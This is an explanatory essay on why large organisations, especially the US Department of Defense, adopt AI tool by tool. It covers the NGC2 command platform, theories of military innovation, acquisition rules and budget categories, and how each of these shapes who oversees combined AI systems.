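# Why large organisations adopt AI piecemeal, and how that shapes oversight

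## What is piecemeal AI adoption, and what would it mean to own its safety?

Piecemeal adoption means taking up artificial intelligence (AI) tool by tool, through separate decisions by separate offices, without a plan for how the tools will work together. Large organisations seldom adopt AI as one planned system. One office buys a transcription tool, another tries out a chatbot, and sometimes a supplier adds an AI feature to software the organisation already licenses. This happens in hospitals, city governments and companies as well as armies. It matters for oversight because each office tends to look after its own tool, while the tools may share data, users and decisions. The process is unusually well documented at the US Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, because Congress's auditors publish detailed reports on what it buys and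 how.

In the summer of 2026 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week fighting a mock battle across Fort Irwin, a training ground in the Mojave Desert. Commanders coordinated it through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that pulls information from many military systems onto one screen. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), the platform combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, including tools for radio communications, electromagnetic warfare, planning, drone operations and unit tracking. Some soldiers lost parts of the platform when connections failed. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

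Several offices pay for that screen. The Army divides NGC2 into four layers, each with its own programme manager: applications, the data they use, computing infrastructure, and transport, which is the radios and satellite links that carry information between users. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its report *Army Modernization* (2026) lists the Army's funding requests for fiscal year 2026: $215 million for applications, $140 million for data, $1.2 billion for infrastructure and $1.7 billion for transport. The Army buys the software under one set of acquisition rules and the hardware under at least three others. Officials told GAO that each component programme would have a cost estimate, but that there was none for the full effort. GAO recommended making one, and DOD agreed.

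### Integrators and owners

NGC2 is a mild case, since the Army does have a plan for joining the pieces. It pays an integrator, meaning a company or office that joins components from several suppliers into one working system. The defence company Anduril took on that job for the 4th Infantry Division under a $99.6 million agreement lasting 11 months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Lockheed Martin leads the same work at the 25th Infantry Division, and in June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both, as the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) records. Without an integrator, the staff do the joining. Cameron Stanley, DOD's chief AI officer, has described how people used to move target detections by hand among eight or nine systems, in remarks that appear in CSIS's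 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Tools joined together can be unsafe in ways that no single tool is. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the NGC2 prototype, rated the platform "very high risk" in an internal memo. Any authorised user could open any application and any data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The platform also hosted outside applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment, one of them with 25 high-severity flaws in its code. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports both the memo and the replies to it. Palantir, one of the suppliers, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Both the memo and Palantir's reply can be true, because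 a supplier can vouch for its own component even when the system around it lets every user see everything. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Chiulli's supervisor said it had helped the Army sort and mitigate the weaknesses.

Chiulli was examining system-level safety, at least on the security side. System-level safety concerns whether the whole arrangement of tools, data, people and procedures avoids harm, as distinct from whether each tool works. Its owner is a named person or office with the authority, money and information to find a hazard in the whole arrangement and stop it. An owner needs all three, because someone with only information can report a hazard but not stop it, someone with authority but no information will not know when to act, and neither can pay for a fix without money.

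Organisations often hand these three things to different people. An authorising official like Chiulli decides on the authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it may run on a government network. That official has a reason to look for intruders and leaks, but much less reason to notice when one application's wrong guess becomes another's input. An integrator sees how everything connects but cannot order a division to switch the system off. For DOD as a whole, the obvious candidate is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a post that dates from the reorganisation of 2021 and 2022. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a federated arrangement in which the CDAO leads on policy and guidance, while the services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff and resources themselves. *The Governance Inversion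 Hypothesis* (2026) argues that in both companies and public bodies, it becomes hard to identify who has actual authority over an AI system when technical teams, legal units, cloud providers and outside vendors all shape what it does. The paper argues from organisational theory, so it explains how a system might end up without an owner but does not measure how often that happens.

### Three jobs called oversight

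People use the word "oversight" for at least three jobs, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Approving a purchase means checking that the organisation needs the product, that the price is fair and that the contract follows the rules. GAO's complaint about the missing cost estimate concerns this step. Testing a product means finding out whether it does what its maker promises. The most demanding kind of test, the operational test, has typical users use the product under realistic conditions. Being responsible for the combined effect means having to act when tools that each passed their tests do harm together.

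The Army can show that it does much of the first two jobs. Joe Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernisation, told Axios that every NGC2 application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army testers have also examined the assembled platform. After an event in January and February 2026, they reported progress across all four layers, but noted that the event had not stressed the communications links to their full capacity and that later tests should simulate degraded networks. Each test covers only one version, at one site, for a few weeks. When a vendor ships an update or the Army adds another application, the platform in use no longer quite matches the one tested, and the third job is to decide whether the difference matters.

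### How AI gets in

A large public body buys almost anything in the same order. Staff write a requirement, the formal statement of what the buyer needs, and the legislature or a finance office sets money aside. Contracting officers invite offers, compare them, negotiate and sign. Testers check the product against the requirement, and then people use it while officials monitor the supplier's performance until the contract closes. The US Department of Defense (DOD) has a faster version for software, the software acquisition pathway, in which a small team of users, developers, testers and security experts delivers the product in successive releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) calls this pathway DOD's primary mechanism for buying software-intensive capabilities. Either way, oversight relies heavily on the requirement, because testers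 use it to judge the product and the buyer uses it to hold the supplier to account.

Organisations often acquire AI piecemeal. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government, bought software to track building maintenance and received a customer-service chatbot with it. Officials said the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, not in answer to any defined requirement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In another of GAO's cases, the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed a planning tool quickly and got it through an existing contract, but the contract's terms did not let the agency require the vendor to test the tool after the award. According to GAO, agencies that acquire AI this way get new capabilities sooner but run more risk of unexpected costs and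 of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time.

Armed forces have more ways around the usual order. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes four routes by which AI reaches soldiers. Sanctioned programmes come from the top, with senior sponsors and their own funding. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to detect objects in drone video. Exercises let developers and troops try a tool before anyone commits to buying it. At Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces used BigBear.ai's ConductorOS to fuse sensor data during live-fire and amphibious operations. Kreps warns that good results in exercises may overstate how ready a tool is, because exercises lack the stress and unpredictability of facing a real enemy.

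Her third route is unsanctioned or "shadow" use, in which a unit adapts a commercial or open-source tool without approval. Her example is a US soldier who, during exercises in the Pacific, paired a reconnaissance drone with a first-person-view drone to improve targeting, with no directive or training for it. This is more a tactic than an AI tool. Kreps also mentions using language models to draft intelligence summaries, but documents no particular case, perhaps because shadow use bypasses official paperwork. She gives a close parallel from Ukraine, where soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because it was easy. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024.

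Ukraine also provides an example of updates in the field. Developers of Delta, the country's battlefield information system, added features to the live software while units were fighting, including automated target recognition, and the updates arrived in days instead of months. Here the original system had official backing, but units might be using a version that no independent tester had seen.

The routes overlap. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps started the Scarlet Dragon exercise series in 2020 in the basement of its headquarters. The exercises now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War, and a recent round used Maven's targeting software, which came from a sanctioned programme. A tool can therefore enter by one route and spread by another, and the office that first approved it may know little about where it is now used.

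### How much there is

CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific scenarios in which it uses AI, as of February 2026. Most executive agencies must keep and publish an inventory of their use cases, but DOD is exempt and its list is not public. Because of this exemption, GAO had inventories from only 11 of the 12 agencies it chose for a 2025 review of generative AI. For its later study of AI purchases, GAO picked the DOD examples from a classified list of over 200 activities.

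Agencies across the federal government reported 3,611 use cases in 2025, almost 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. This does not show that the military uses a tenth as much AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that the published inventories contain only what agencies can share. Use cases also vary in scope, since an assistant for office staff counts as one and so does a system that recognises targets. NGC2 could be listed as one use case or forty. Shadow use is unlikely to appear at all. Even a complete inventory of separate items would not show which of them feed one another, which is what an owner would most need to know.

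### Three rival claims

Piecemeal adoption could plausibly weaken oversight. Each office checks its own tool, nobody is responsible for hazards that arise between tools, and outside checkers have no single file to open or person to question. Kreps gives an example from NATO, whose officials have acknowledged that member states run AI systems with different confidence thresholds and operating rules, so two allies may read the same data differently without either system malfunctioning. However, much of her argument about the consequences rests on imagined cases, such as two allied teams that receive the same intelligence and fire at different moments. If piecemeal adoption does weaken oversight, organisations that plan their AI as a whole should catch more of these hazards than equally careful organisations that do not.

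The common-cause claim concerns the words "equally careful". It holds that piecemeal buying and weak oversight both result from something else, so joining up the purchases would not strengthen oversight. One possible cause is haste. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "speed wins" and, as Lawfare reports, tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that accelerated military adoption has lowered safety thresholds. Another possible cause is secrecy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds minimal transparency about AI in warfighting, and a growing role for industry in testing and overseeing products it profits from. Or there may be too few staff, who would struggle to oversee even one large planned system. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles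 to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

The NGC2 memo is consistent with either claim. Putting sixty vendors' products on one platform is the kind of arrangement the weakening claim is about. But Anduril boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, and a team in a hurry might well leave access controls and logs for later, even if it had written all the code itself.

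The opposing containment claim is that piecemeal adoption is safer because failures stay small and local. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* partly supports this. It favours starting small and experimenting in a controlled way, so that inevitable failures happen quickly and provide lessons, and it cites an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, double the rate for other projects. At that failure rate, a dozen modest projects look wiser than one enormous one. NGC2 also offers a little support. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and quarantined it while investigators looked into the cause, which is easier to do with a separate module than with a single integrated system.

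But containment works only if the tools are separate enough to keep a fault in one from spreading to others, and if the organisation learns from its small failures. A common data layer makes the tools less separate. GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies in depth, including DOD, and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from those purchases because their policies did not require it. All four have agreed to change that.

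## Why do armed services embrace some new technologies and sideline others?

Offices choose their tools separately, but their choices follow patterns. Armed services have adopted some inventions within a few years and shelved others after successful trials. Political scientists have debated the reasons for decades, mostly using evidence from ships, aircraft and missiles. Each of their theories also implies something about which AI tools a service will adopt or reject, and who will sponsor them.

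### What pushes a service to change

Sometimes civilians force the change. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Posen, 2014; first published in 1984) combines two theories to explain how. Organisation theory suggests that armed forces, left alone, will stick to the routines they know. Balance-of-power theory suggests that political leaders will interfere when a foreign threat grows. Those leaders seldom know enough to redesign a military, so they look for "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians.

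Posen's classic case is British air defence before the Second World War. In the 1920s and 1930s the leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed that bombers alone could win a war. Allan Mallinson, writing in *The Spectator*, notes that few officers gained promotion unless they embraced this doctrine, and that it made defence against bombers look futile. The RAF formed Fighter Command only in 1936, and in 1937 a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, pressed the service to put fighters ahead of bombers. Britain built the world's first integrated air defence system, which combined radar, fighter aircraft and a network for relaying warnings, and used it to win the Battle of Britain. But civilians did not do this alone. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* also credits a reorganisation of the RAF and a small group of advocates that included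 officers.

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen credits peacetime innovation mainly to officers, and finds that it has come from analysis and the politics of promotion. Senior officers who believe in a new way of fighting open a career path for the juniors who practise it, then wait until some of those juniors are running the service. US naval aviation is the standard example. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so a young officer could choose flying and still hope to become an admiral. The process takes about as long as a career.

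The US Navy's shift from open-ocean to coastal operations after the Cold War also fits Rosen's account better than Posen's. Influence passed from submariners to aviators and surface sailors, and officers backed decisions that put their own futures in the Navy at risk. *From the Sea and Back Again* treats the episode as evidence against the view that a service can hardly change course unless politicians step in.

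Rivalry between services can also push them to change. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compared two nuclear missiles that the US Navy developed for its submarines, each when national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons. The Navy offered Polaris as an alternative to those weapons, when the two services were competing intensely, and the Air Force's forces became better able to survive an attack. The Navy offered Trident II as a complement, when the services were used to cooperating, and no such improvement followed. Two cases cannot prove much, and Cote found the link weaker for Trident II than for Polaris. The contrast still matters for oversight because a rival service has the expertise and motive to point out flaws in another's weapons. The Navy may have done part of an outside checker's job until the services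 began to cooperate.

Other changes start with the people doing the fighting. Germany designed its 88 mm gun to shoot down aircraft, but German gunners in the Spanish Civil War turned it on tanks. In 1937 the army's review of anti-tank weapons dismissed the idea, yet the 88 later became one of the best-known anti-tank guns of the Second World War. Studies of innovation cover ministers and generals much more than gunners like these. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, observes a similar imbalance in policy, with most of the effort to make the US military more inventive directed at the services and above, and less at helping units innovate themselves.

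### What a service turns away

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, offered an explanation for why armed services reject some technologies in his book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings). He argued that every agency has interests to preserve and promote, and that the chief one is its "organisational essence", the dominant group's idea of what the organisation is for. In an air force run by pilots, that means flying combat aircraft. Leaders will protect this essence, seek tools that serve it and neglect jobs outside it, even useful ones.

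Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy troops near friendly ones, is typical of the jobs that armed services neglect. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, note that Air Force officers played it down in 1991. Over the next two decades the United States invested heavily in two new fighters but developed no dedicated replacement for the A-10, the aircraft that specialises in close air support. Monten and Bennett also found that the services preferred weapons that suited their culture over those that would have brought them the biggest budgets. If so, offering a service more money may not be enough to make it want a weapon.

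The Air Force, "the service of pilots", led the adoption of Predator and Reaper drones after 2001, as a Hoover Institution series on the period notes. This is an awkward case for Halperin's theory, but the theory can accommodate it because those drones mostly watched and attacked insurgents who had no air force, and did not displace fighters and bombers. But a theory that can explain both adoption and refusal needs a way to tell in advance which tools count as a threat.

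Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military technology depends on how much money it needs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Andrew Imbrie applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019). He took from Horowitz a distinction between sustaining technologies, which help people do their present jobs, and disruptive ones, which make some of those jobs less important. Software that reviews surveillance footage is sustaining and threatens nobody's role, whereas an autonomous system that manages a battle is disruptive.

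Horowitz's example of a disruptive technology is the X-47B, a semi-stealthy pilotless jet that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Navy never made it a programme of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget. By August 2013, Fortune (2013) was already describing it as a demonstrator that would never see active service. Meanwhile, the Navy was actively developing Triton, a drone that watches the oceans. Its plans for a later carrier drone shifted to a less stealthy surveillance aircraft and finally to the Stingray, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Next-Gen Autonomy* puts the Stingray plan at 76 aircraft for $13 billion or more.

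Halperin and Horowitz would lead one to expect this outcome, because a tanker extends the reach of piloted jets, whereas a strike drone would have taken over some of their missions. The case is not conclusive, however. The X-47B was a demonstrator from the start, so its retirement alone is weak evidence, and the Navy may also have needed tankers more than an unproven drone for defended airspace. The later plans are better evidence, because they kept moving towards the job that pilots minded least.

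### Is AI more like electricity?

Most of these theories grew out of studies of particular weapons. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that this has skewed the field, and cites a systematic review of 60 cases of military innovation that leaves out electricity.

Ding and Dafoe class electricity as a general-purpose technology and think AI is plausibly one too. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads to many kinds of uses and users, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. Aircraft engines don't qualify because they have too few uses. In early electric factories, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy while the motor still drove the old shafts and belts. The main gains came after factories changed the surrounding machinery and gave each machine its own motor.

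Armed forces took up electricity in the same gradual way, with different branches moving at different speeds over many decades. They used it for searchlights, wireless telegraphy, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military needs a strong civilian industry to make full use of such a technology. Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person until 1930, and its military could not take full advantage of electrification.

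The theory rests on a single case, military electrification, chosen because electricity is the prototype of a general-purpose technology, so the case illustrates the theory more than it tests it. If the theory is right, though, rivalry and haste aren't needed to explain piecemeal adoption. Nobody in 1890 could have planned military electrification as one system, because nobody knew what all the uses would be. That supports one version of the common-cause claim, in which separate tools spread because of the technology itself, even in a perfectly disciplined organisation. Such an organisation would still have to decide who looks after the connections between the tools.

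### What follows for AI

Most of these theorists were not writing about AI, so the predictions below are inferences from their mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Tools a service takes up | Likely sponsor | What it turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Tools that political leaders link to a foreign threat | Ministers and maverick officers | Anything that upsets routine, until ministers insist |
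| Promotion paths | Tools that offer their users a career | Senior officers who back a new specialism | Tools whose experts never get a command |
| Rivalry between services | Tools that win a mission from another service | Service chiefs | Shared tools that bring no one service credit |
| Core mission | Aids for the pilots, gunners or captains who dominate | The dominant branch | Replacements for those people |
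| Adoption capacity | Cheap tools that fit existing jobs | Almost any office with a small budget | Tools that need new units, training and doctrine |
| Innovation from the field | Whatever solves this week's problem | Junior officers and troops | Official tools that get in the way |
| General-purpose technology | Many small uses, spread over decades | Many branches, relying on civilian firms | Little outright, but uses that need wider changes come late |

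Several of these mechanisms favour software that helps existing specialists do existing work faster. The theorists do not discuss what this means for oversight. If a tool threatens nobody's job or budget, nobody inside the organisation has a reason to object, so senior officials and legislators may never hear an argument about it. By contrast, Congress, the Navy and the Secretary of Defense's office argued over the carrier drone for years. A tool that threatens no careers inside the organisation can still affect people outside it. Project Maven began as software for sorting drone video, which alarmed no branch of the US military, and grew into a system for choosing targets.

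The predictions differ most on tools that several services must share and on what happens when a tool performs worse than expected. Two cases from the US military help compare the predictions on these points.

### Apaches and Shadows

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a critical account of the Army's attempt to pair attack helicopters with drones. Jake Steckler witnessed the effort as an Army aviation officer in a squadron that took part.

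Teaming drones with Apache helicopters started well. A unit called Task Force ODIN did this in Iraq in 2006, and the colonel who commanded the brigade said it raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force kept experimenting and upgrading, and assigned each aircraft according to the mission. The drones also did things that helicopters could not, such as keeping continuous watch overhead and relaying radio messages beyond the line of sight.

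The Army's version, from 2014, was more conservative. It was losing its old scout helicopters, so it put Apaches and Shadow drones under one command to fill the gap. It chose the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and the manufacturer, Textron, had designed it to let an Apache pilot take control. The drone's job was to find and mark targets for the helicopter. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, resisted calls for more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

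This closely matches Halperin's theory, because the Army accepted the drone as an aid to pilots but rejected it as a rival. Horowitz's theory also fits, since pairing drones with pilots required much less change than building a force around drones would have.

Neither theory explains what happened next. It soon became clear that the pairing did not make units more effective, partly because the Shadow was growing obsolete. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. One company commander said that better surveillance aircraft were already available in theatre. Yet the Army kept the programme until 2025, spending hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of working hours on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end, the Army was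 still publishing papers that praised it.

Halperin's theory alone does not explain why pilots kept a drone that did not help them. Steckler blames career incentives and missing feedback. The Army promoted people who persisted and reported success, and junior commanders had no good way to report that the idea was not working. Promotion, which in Rosen's account protects promising ideas, here protected a failing one. Soldiers in the field also innovated in a modest way, by deciding what to leave at home, but this changed nothing at headquarters.

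The people who knew about the problem had no authority over the programme, and those in charge were receiving good news. An auditor who relied on the Army's own papers would have learned little about what units did. The drones cost money, but Steckler reports no deaths. The same pattern would be more dangerous with a tool that people kept using.

### A network that no service can build alone

The other case is a tool that every service needs to share. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is DOD's plan to connect selected US and allied forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), DOD expects it to let commanders share data and act on it more quickly. CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single system, and it depends on contributions from all the services. The Army pursued its part through a series of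 exercises called Project Convergence, the Navy through Project Overmatch, and the Air Force through the Advanced Battle Management System.

An earlier GAO audit found that DOD had not yet defined which existing systems would contribute to the network or what new ones it would need. In April 2025, six years into the effort, GAO reported that the services were still pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. GAO expected this approach to deliver capability much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all. Services that work separately can easily pay twice for similar tools and then pay again to connect them. The auditors also identified several cross-organisational problems that nobody was addressing. Stars and Stripes (2025) described progress so far as "piecemeal".

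Rivalry seems to have helped with Polaris but not with joint networks. One difference is that a submarine missile can do its job without the Air Force, while a joint network is useful only if its parts connect. A service that builds the best part has achieved little if the others cannot connect to it. Competition can improve each part without anyone being responsible for connecting them.

The audit does not show that the services were defending their turf. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, stress that people who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. When each team sees a different part of the situation imperfectly, somebody has to decide who should tell what to whom. The services might all have wanted the network and still produced isolated projects if nobody had that job.

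These explanations call for different remedies. GAO's recommendations included a framework to guide investments and measure progress. If the services lack coordination, a framework could help a lot. If they are protecting their budgets and missions, they will write their existing projects into it and continue as before, and someone above them will need the power to refuse funding. How the services behave once DOD has a framework would be better evidence of which explanation is right than anything in the 2025 audit.

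Reorganising the services would not necessarily end their arguments. Bendor and Hammond recall political scientist Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget, which considered proposals to replace the separate services with commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defence. The Air Force and Navy would then have fought over nuclear weapons inside the all-out war command, while the Air Force's internal quarrel between tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a dispute between commands. Schilling thought the change would still matter, because it would alter the conditions under which people settled each dispute. By the same reasoning, a single office for AI would not make the Army and Navy agree, but it would determine who handled their disagreement.

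### Do crises quiet the rivalries?

The idea that policy emerges from bargaining among officials owes much to Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). Bendor and Hammond admired this work but criticised its reasoning. They found its assumptions hard to pin down and several of its propositions only loosely connected to them. The bargaining model had so many variables that nobody could isolate the effect of any one. Although it described politics inside a hierarchy, it included almost nothing about how the hierarchy affects the politics. They asked, for example, why presidents would need to bargain with officials they appointed and can dismiss.

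They also pointed out that officials with the same goals may disagree because they hold different beliefs about what will work. Lundy's remark about drones could have been a defence of helicopter budgets, or an honest judgement that helicopters were the better investment. Better evidence can correct a mistaken judgement, but it will do little to sway officials who are protecting a budget.

Imbrie accepts that the theory was under-specified and tries to say when it applies. On Imbrie's account, bureaucratic politics matters:

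- less during a crisis, when presidential authority is at its height, than in calmer times;
- more while officials are formulating and carrying out a policy than when leaders set the agenda or choose among options;
- more when career officials make the decisions than when political appointees do;
- less over the use of force than over the division of scarce resources.

In 2019 all four conditions pointed to a large role for bureaucracies in military AI. There was no immediate crisis. Governments had published their strategies and were moving on to the details. Few leaders understood the technology, which left career officials and experts to answer the important questions. DOD's 2020 budget request included less than $1 billion for AI.

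Monten and Bennett had already tested similar conditions on the 1991 Gulf War. They chose a case that several theories should explain well, because the crisis had the president's full attention while the services were fighting over a shrinking budget. President George H. W. Bush dominated the main decisions. Turf fights faded during the crisis and returned afterwards in the defence budget debates. Organisational culture shaped the targets, tactics and choice of weapons throughout, and Marine officers pushed for an amphibious assault although casualties were likely to be high.

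The 2026 war with Iran is a rough test of the same claim for AI. By Steckler's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, with Maven speeding up the targeting. A much cheaper weapon, the LUCAS attack drone, was flying in combat less than a year after SpektreWorks, a small manufacturer, won a contract for it in the summer of 2025.

This supports Imbrie less than it first seems to, because the war increased the use of tools that DOD already had, which is different from overcoming resistance to new ones. Maven was already years old, and both the SpektreWorks contract, under a programme that dated from 2022, and the Pentagon's January 2026 call for speed came before the war. Steckler judges that AI made the air campaign faster and larger without changing how the United States fights, which in Ding and Dafoe's terms means that the military had installed the electric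 motor but kept the shafts and belts.

Monten and Bennett's findings broadly suggest that a crisis gives leaders more control over whether and where to fight, while the services' habits still shape how they fight. Steckler expects most barriers to military AI to survive a limited war, and thinks only a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of them. Ukraine is the nearest example of such a war. Senior leaders there at first resisted small piloted drones, and later drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because they seemed low-tech. Front-line need overrode their doubts. So the size of the threat may matter more than whether there is a crisis, which is closer to Posen's view than to Imbrie's.

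Imbrie's other conditions have changed unevenly since 2019. Political appointees now set the pace for military AI, which should weaken the bureaucracies. But the services still carry out the policy, and Imbrie expects bureaucracies to have the most influence at that stage. Leaders at the top can therefore order rapid adoption of AI while dozens of separate offices still choose the tools.

A crisis may also suppress useful objections along with self-interested ones. Monten and Bennett note that in a crisis officials find it harder to take a dispute to Congress, the press or the public against the president's wishes. Some of these disputes would be attempts to protect turf, but others would include warnings that a tool is not ready. Outsiders often learn of such problems because someone inside is trying to win a dispute.

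## How do budgets and contracts decide which AI gets bought?

An armed service may want a tool and still not get it, because someone has to write a requirement, find money in the right budget category, sign a contract, arrange tests and pay for upkeep. Each step makes some tools easier to buy than others, often for reasons that have little to do with how good the tools are.

### One tool through the cycle

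Cyclops is software that uses computer vision to improve targeting on the XM-30, a US Army infantry combat vehicle. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the Army usually leaves a tool like this to the office that manages the vehicle, and that office fits the buying strategy, contract and tests to the vehicle programme. A tool for one vehicle therefore has a sponsor to write its requirement, but software that would serve tanks, helicopters and infantry equally well has no obvious sponsor. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, warns that separate offices may develop incompatible tools for the same job.

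Requirements also favour products that buyers already know how to describe. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its April 2026 study of AI purchases said they had trouble defining requirements for AI and too little access to data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a team buying AI to help with benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors. A buyer in that position is likely to rely on the vendor's description of the product.

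Planners have to ask for money long before they can spend it. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense until January 2025, and Aaron Sherman, who wrote her speeches, describe a normal cycle of two years for planning, budgeting and winning approval from Congress. In the summer of 2023, they recall, the Department of Defense had already sent Congress its request for the fiscal year starting that October, so the next budget that officials could still shape would not begin until October 2024. The managers of an established vehicle programme already have a budget line and can try to fit new software into it, but someone with a new idea must wait or find money that another programme can spare.

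Late budgets widen this gap. When Congress misses a budget deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which largely freezes spending at existing amounts, line by line. This is inconvenient for programmes that have a budget line, but it can stop those without one. Between 2011 and 2023, DOD spent nearly five years in total under such resolutions.

The contract is the next hurdle. Most US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook that requires, among other things, market research and several layers of approval. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under these rules can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. Firms that already sell to the government know the rules and can usually afford the wait. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*,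 Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw DOD as an attractive customer despite its contracting process, and preferred agreements they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on. These preferences help predict which firms will bid, but they are weak evidence of which terms best protect the buyer.

Testing requirements make it harder to use an AI tool outside the place it was first adopted. Courtney notes that each military service's testers decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approved an AI tool that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Software also needs an authority to operate, which routinely takes three to six months or longer in every service. In the Army, approval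 for the office network does not cover devices in the field. A vendor may release a new version of a model before the previous one has all its approvals.

Upkeep has been the hardest step so far for Cyclops. Officials told GAO about proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. Other Army officials told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cloud services and computing power it will need for years afterwards. This makes a tool that is cheap to buy but expensive to run look like a better bargain than it is. The people who sign the contract may also have moved to other posts before the larger bills arrive.

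### Why the valley of death is a budget problem

Officials call the gap between a successful trial and a funded programme the valley of death. Much of it comes from how Congress divides defence money into categories. A prototype normally runs on research and development money, while buying hundreds of copies takes procurement money and running them takes operating money. An office cannot freely swap one kind for another. For a prototype to go straight into production, somebody must have requested procurement money about two years earlier, before anyone knew whether the prototype would work. If nobody did, the customer cannot place an order, even if it is happy with the prototype.

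In 2021, US Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks asked the Pentagon's technology chief to map how inventions reach the troops. The map showed projects stalling between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a programme of record, and between an established programme and production in useful numbers. Officials later listed more than 40 barriers.

Hicks and Sherman accept that the valleys are useful when they weed out weaker ideas, but think they also stop good ones and give established suppliers an unfair advantage. One DOD scheme tested 23 experimental projects in the field and judged nine of them mature enough to hand to the services. Without knowing how good the other 14 were, nobody can tell whether that was sensible filtering or waste. VA offers a clearer case of useful filtering. It paid a vendor to build a system that searched veterans' survey answers for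 signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it in January 2023, before it went into production, because it did not improve on existing tools by enough to justify the cost. However, officials told GAO that they wrote down no lessons, although VA was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

Congress can remove the budget categories. It has given the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, some "colorless money", which DIU can spend on research, purchases or maintenance. But the categories also help legislators control what the military buys. In July 2023 Senate appropriators, who write the spending bills, objected that letting DOD start new programmes at will "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress". Part of the valley of death is therefore a side effect of oversight, which is one reason the system has been so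 hard to reform.

The valley also encourages piecemeal adoption, because the easiest way across is to add AI to something that already has a budget line, such as a vehicle or an office software licence. Each addition then comes under the managers and contract of whatever it was added to. A system that joins the additions together would need its own budget line.

### Thirteen purchases up close

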